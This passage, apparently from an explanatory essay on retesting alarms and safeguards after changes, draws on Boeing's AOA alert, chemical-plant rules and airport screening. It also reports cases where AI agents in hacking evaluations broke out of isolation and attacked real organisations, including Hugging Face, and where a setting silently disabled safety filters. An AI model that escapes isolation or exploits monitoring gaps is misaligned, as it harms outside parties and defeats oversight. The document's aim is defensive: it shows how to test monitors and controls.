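| Delete the oldest backup | Yes | No | Ask | Find out what happened |
| Send an e-mail | No | No | Go ahead, judging by the label | Find out what happened |

MCP's labels contrast "destructive" actions with "additive" ones, and sending an e-mail or making a payment adds something without deleting anything. A supplier could honestly label either as non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the e-mail. A company that uses the labels to decide when to ask for approval therefore needs its own list of irreversible actions.

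The labels are only hints because nothing forces them to be true. A supplier can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Under the protocol, agent software is supposed to distrust labels unless it has another reason to trust the supplier, and many suppliers provide no labels. A tool labeled idempotent may not be, since idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", according to US National Security Agency guidance quoted by TinyFish. A company can test the label by sending the same request twice in a test account and counting the results. It should also try sending both requests at once and repeating the request after the key has expired.

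For a tool that passes, one approval could cover one action and its key, with up to three attempts before the key expires. The person would decide once whether to issue the refund and wouldn't be asked again just because a reply was lost. A refund for another order would have a different key and need a new approval.

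## What must be tested again after a change?

After a change, people should retest whatever depends on what changed, including the alarms meant to signal its faults. These alarms are easy to forget because one that has stopped working looks the same as a working one when there is no fault.

Suppose a clinic tests its cold-room alarm in January by warming the sensor, and the nurse on duty gets a call within a minute. Any of five later changes could make that result out of date.

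| What changes | Example | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A thinner door lets the room warm twice as fast | Staff have half as long to respond |
| The monitor | New software can't read the old sensor | The alarm never sounds |
| The threshold | Someone raises the limit to 9°C during a repair and leaves it there | The alarm sounds after the vaccines have spoiled |
| The environment | The clinic puts a heater outside the door | Door openings set off false alarms again |
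| The staff | The nurse whose phone gets the call leaves | The alarm reaches nobody |

An alarm can become less useful because the system has improved. The loose health check from the earlier calculation had a positive predictive value of 9% when one run in 1,000 was faulty. If engineers reduce faults to one run in 10,000, the same check still raises about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs but only ten true ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 1%.

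### The Boeing alert that most aircraft lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert called "AOA Disagree" was supposed to appear if the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment, but it didn't work on about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft Boeing had delivered by November 2018. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the fault to a fix for a different one.

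In early 2015, Boeing's supplier delivered software in which the alert worked without any optional equipment, as Boeing wanted. That May, Boeing reported that the alert could appear at the same time as a "fail flag", which means a sensor has no valid reading. Comparing a valid reading with an invalid one is meaningless, so the supplier changed the software to show the alert only if the angle-of-attack indicator was also on the display. That indicator was an optional dial that fewer than 20% of the aircraft had. Boeing retested the fail flag, found the problem solved and closed its report two weeks after the change.

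A fuller retest would have had six cases.

| Sensor readings | Aircraft with the dial | Aircraft without the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree | No alert, correct | No alert, correct |
| One is invalid | No alert, correct | No alert, correct |
| They differ by 21 degrees | Alert, correct | No alert, wrong |

Five of the six results were right, and the wrong one was on the most common kind of aircraft.

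Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided that the missing alert didn't make the aircraft less safe and put off the repair until 2020. It didn't tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a year later it gave the airline Lion Air a manual that described a working alert.

On 28 October 2018, technicians replaced a sensor on a Lion Air aircraft. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect the error. The aircraft crashed the next day, killing 189 people.

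It is uncertain how much a working alert would have helped. In a May 2019 statement reprinted by ASDNews (2019), Boeing called the alert supplemental information that isn't necessary for safe flight, and an FAA review board also concluded that its absence wasn't an unsafe condition. The crew that flew the aircraft just before the fatal flight already had three other warning lights and a shaking control column, so one more light might not have changed what they did. The alert could have been more useful to the maintenance staff, because it would have pointed them to the sensors. The congressional investigators count it as one of three missed chances to find the bad sensor.

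After the crash, the repair took about 15 weeks from Boeing's revised requirements to FAA approval.

### Established practice

Since 1992, American plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals have had to follow a federal rule on "management of change". Before making a change, the employer must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers must be trained before the process restarts. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. This confirms that the equipment matches its design and that procedures and training are in place before any hazardous chemical enters.

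The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the same specification as the old one. The exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but it relies on the new part matching its label. Lion Air's technicians thought they were making such a replacement.

A functional test after maintenance covers this gap. The technician gives the new part a known input and compares the output with an independent reference. For an angle sensor, the technician turns it to several measured angles and compares the display with each one. Checking only that the reading moves would miss a sensor that is wrong by 21 degrees, much as the one-ended track test missed the faulty circuit at Fort Totten.

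Software companies often release a change in stages. The new version first goes to perhaps 1% of the servers, and a program compares the error rates of the new and old versions. If the new version does worse, the program restores the old one. Otherwise, the release spreads to more servers.

The small first stage of a release can miss rare faults. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders a day, and the new version handles 1,000 of them and spoils one in 1,000. There is a 37% chance that no order is spoiled on the first day. Once the new version runs on every server, it will spoil about 100 orders a day.

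If a release changes both the system and the program that counts its errors, a fall in the count may mean only that the program has stopped counting, so a team should release the two changes separately. Restoring the old version can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

### Testing an alarm from both sides

An alarm needs two tests. In the first, someone creates the fault and confirms that the right person receives the alarm in time to act. A dead alarm would fail this test, but one that is always on could pass, so the second test checks that the alarm stays silent while the system runs normally.

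A test should introduce the fault at the start of the alarm chain. Pressing a "test" button on the cold room's control panel proves that the siren works, but warming the sensor also tests the wiring, the threshold, the software and the list of phone numbers. A heartbeat doesn't replace this test, since a sensor can send a reading every minute and still have the wrong temperature. The tester should wait for the nurse to describe the message, because a record that the system sent it doesn't show that anyone received it.

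The healthy run should include ordinary disturbances. For the cold room, that means a normal week of deliveries and defrosts, because testing an empty room on a Sunday would prove little.

Anthropic used both kinds of check when it retrained a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests to one of its models. It verified that the new filter still generally reacted to harmful content and that it let through more harmless requests than the old one.

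Another Anthropic filter shows what can happen without the first kind of test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The failure was silent because the setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people had access.

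Anthropic later had a model search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to obtain harmful answers. Many of those attempts could have served as tests of the filter if someone had checked whether it responded. The people making them may not have expected to be blocked, because such exercises often run with filters off. A harmless daily test message written to trigger the filter would have exposed the fault within a day.

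### How many tests are enough?

An alarm that passes one test may still miss many faults. If it misses a share *p* of them, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, an alarm that detects all 30 test faults has a miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 tests without a miss. One miss in those 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

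The rule also applies to false alarms. If a month passes without one, we can conclude with the same confidence that they occur less often than about once every ten days.

The rule gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's review of its old conversations proved. Staff read 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged ones, up to about 10% of the 378, or some 35 conversations, could still contain such misuse. The rule isn't needed for the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither source, because staff read them all.

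The arithmetic matters less than its two assumptions, that the tests are independent and that they resemble the faults that will really occur. Warming the same sensor 300 times in one afternoon is close to running one test. Boeing could have tested its alert 300 times on an aircraft with the optional dial and seen 300 correct results, even though the alert did not work on aircraft without the dial.

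The rule does not work against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Even if 300 random attempts to leave a restricted area fail, a capable agent may still find a route that nobody tried. Testing against such an agent requires people or models that search just as hard.

After a relevant change, the test count starts again from zero because the earlier tests were of a different system. Proving a small miss rate therefore takes a lot of testing if the system changes every month.

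### Testing the people who watch

A person who monitors a system can also fail without anyone noticing. Airports test for this with the threat image projection described earlier. If the screener reports an inserted weapon, the machine reveals that it was fake. If the screener doesn't report it, the machine records a miss and notifies the screener.

Making targets more common should also help screeners find them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

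The records can also show when attention fails. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed results from inserted images and found that screeners detected fewer threats when bags came quickly and the screener had been at the machine for more than about ten minutes. An airport could therefore shorten shifts at busy times. These tests are limited because screeners may come to recognise the stored images, and a correct click doesn't show that anyone would stop the passenger.

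A company could plant dangerous requests among an agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did in its tester study. One planted request per person is enough to estimate a group's average performance but not to judge an individual.

Planted requests can expose a poor reviewer quickly. Someone who refuses only 17% of dangerous commands, as the testers did early in their sessions, has a 99.5% chance of approving at least one of the first three planted requests. Proving that a reviewer is good takes far longer. At one planted request a week, 30 correct refusals take about seven months, and by then the company may have replaced the agent. A team of 30 could collect 30 results in a week, but these only measure the team's average, so one person who approves everything could go unnoticed.

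Every planted request is also a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer sees one dangerous request a month and the company adds four fake ones, so that 80% of the requests that look dangerous are tests. Refusing is still the right answer to all five, so the reviewer has little reason to discount them when deciding. But if each refusal led to a half-hour investigation, the fakes would waste two hours a month, and people would learn to expect nothing from investigations. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has answered.

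Planted requests can also damage trust. To limit this, the company should announce that tests will happen, but not when, and use the results to change shifts or reduce the number of prompts.

AI developers could also plant faults to test the staff who check training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. Planting a few environments with known flaws would show how often reviewers make this mistake.

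### How late did developers find failures of isolation?

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so safety depended heavily on isolating the test environments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | Unauthorised internet access, 26 May | Earliest of three incidents, April |
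| Developer identified the harm to outsiders | 20 July | 24 July |
| What led to the discovery | A security alarm and Hugging Face's own announcement | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Approximate delay | Eight weeks | Three months |

Some staff at OpenAI saw signs much earlier. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. This may have seemed reasonable, since a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. The security analysts described earlier face the same difficulty with administrators who work at night.

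On 5 July, after a service used by the agents crashed, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders closed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. As with Boeing's alert, fixing the known fault didn't show that the whole safeguard worked. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July didn't show this either, because agents could try other methods.

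The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

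OpenAI had processes for validating its security before the incident, but it now says that establishing a guarantee once is not enough. Its environments change quickly, and several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together create a gap. It plans regular automated tests in which its own models try to break the controls. Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

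In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had misunderstood its testing partner about the setup. Both believed internet access was closed when it was open, and neither had adequately checked beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of every route to the internet, or live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

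The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected real organisations. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such runs, which is a poor way to find something so rare. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Trying to open an outside web page before the first run would have been a far better test, because the connection was open every time.

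In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The sampling figures make that criticism plausible, although a larger review might have found the incidents eventually. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

In a later assessment, Anthropic says its checks of the models before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test in which a hacking task is set up wrongly and has no permitted solution. OpenAI's experience suggests this is useful, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages came from those 198.

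The models in Anthropic's incidents often mistook real systems for part of the exercise. People who know that their employer plants fake dangerous requests could make the same mistake with a real one, so the employer needs to tell them to treat every request as real until the system shows otherwise.

### What to test again when an agent changes

Replacing an agent's model changes the agent's behaviour, and it can also change the error rate of an automated reviewer that has stayed the same. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of obvious deletions and 60% of actions that wrongly assume the user's consent. If 80% of the old agent's dangerous actions were obvious deletions and the rest wrongly assumed consent, the reviewer caught 88% overall. If only 20% of the new agent's dangerous actions are obvious deletions, the reviewer catches 67%. The new agent may still be safer if it attempts fewer dangerous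 actions, so tests should measure both how often it attempts them and what share the reviewer catches.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. The result is encouraging for those products, but a safety test under one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another.

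| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent attempts harm, and how often the reviewer catches it | Planted dangerous tasks, a task with no permitted solution, and the reviewer's misses and wrongful blocks |
| New prompt | Which limits the agent follows | The same tasks with the exact new wording |
| New tool | What an action can reach, and whether it is safe to repeat | Isolation, a repeated request, and the reviewer's rules for that tool |
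| New permission | Which actions skip review | A request just outside the permission, which should be blocked |
| New reviewer or rules | Both of the reviewer's error rates | A stored set of dangerous and harmless actions |
| New environment or supplier | Isolation, logging and the route of alarms | An attempt to reach outside, and a test alarm that a person must confirm |

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the claim becomes false and may mislead the model, but the instruction still applies.

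Standing permissions need similar treatment. Someone who lets an agent run a project's tests without asking has judged one model, one set of tools and one test script. A new model may use the permission differently, and a changed script may do something else. The permission should lapse when any of these changes, and also after a fixed period in case nobody notices a change. For a script, the software can store a fingerprint of the approved contents and ask for approval again if the file no longer matches.

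Permissions that expire create more prompts. If a developer has 20 and they expire every month, they add at most 20 prompts a month, or about one per working day. That is few for someone who would otherwise face dozens a day, and permissions the agent no longer uses would expire without a prompt. But if the software prompts the developer about all 20 on the morning of an update, the developer will probably approve the whole list without reading it, so it should ask about each one when the agent next needs it.

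The same reasoning applies to accounts. As part of its wider security work in 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to its model weights and customer data.

### Which changes deserve a full test?

Engineers can reasonably object that retesting everything after each change takes too long. If each planted task takes two minutes, a full set of 300 takes ten hours, and a team that makes 20 changes a day would need 200 hours of testing every day. A company that required this would either stop improving its software or stop following the requirement.

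Teams usually decide what to retest by ranking changes by what they could break. A new colour on a help page needs no safety test, but a change to what an agent can reach, what it can do without review or who receives an alarm needs a full test before release, even if it is a single line of code. For example, one small setting disabled Anthropic's filters.

Some tests are quick enough to run every time. If a check of internet access takes ten seconds, running it before each of the 141,006 evaluations that Anthropic reviewed would have taken about 390 hours of computer time. People would have needed to look only at the checks that failed.

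Ranking only works if people can tell what a change might break, and they often can't. Boeing's correction looked like a minor repair to a display. OpenAI warns that security gaps can come from changes that didn't seem relevant to security. A full test at fixed intervals, regardless of what anyone thinks has changed, limits the damage from such mistakes. If a safeguard fails silently at a random moment, a weekly test finds the failure after three and a half days on average, provided the test covers it.

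Putting off tests can also make them more disruptive. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before reuse. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Few companies could stop changes for that long, though most would also not want to keep training on environments with known faults.

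If a team releases a change before testing an alarm, it should tell the people who rely on that alarm, as one Boeing employee urged the company in October 2017 to do for pilots. The display can also show the alarm's status as "unknown" and give the date of the last successful test.
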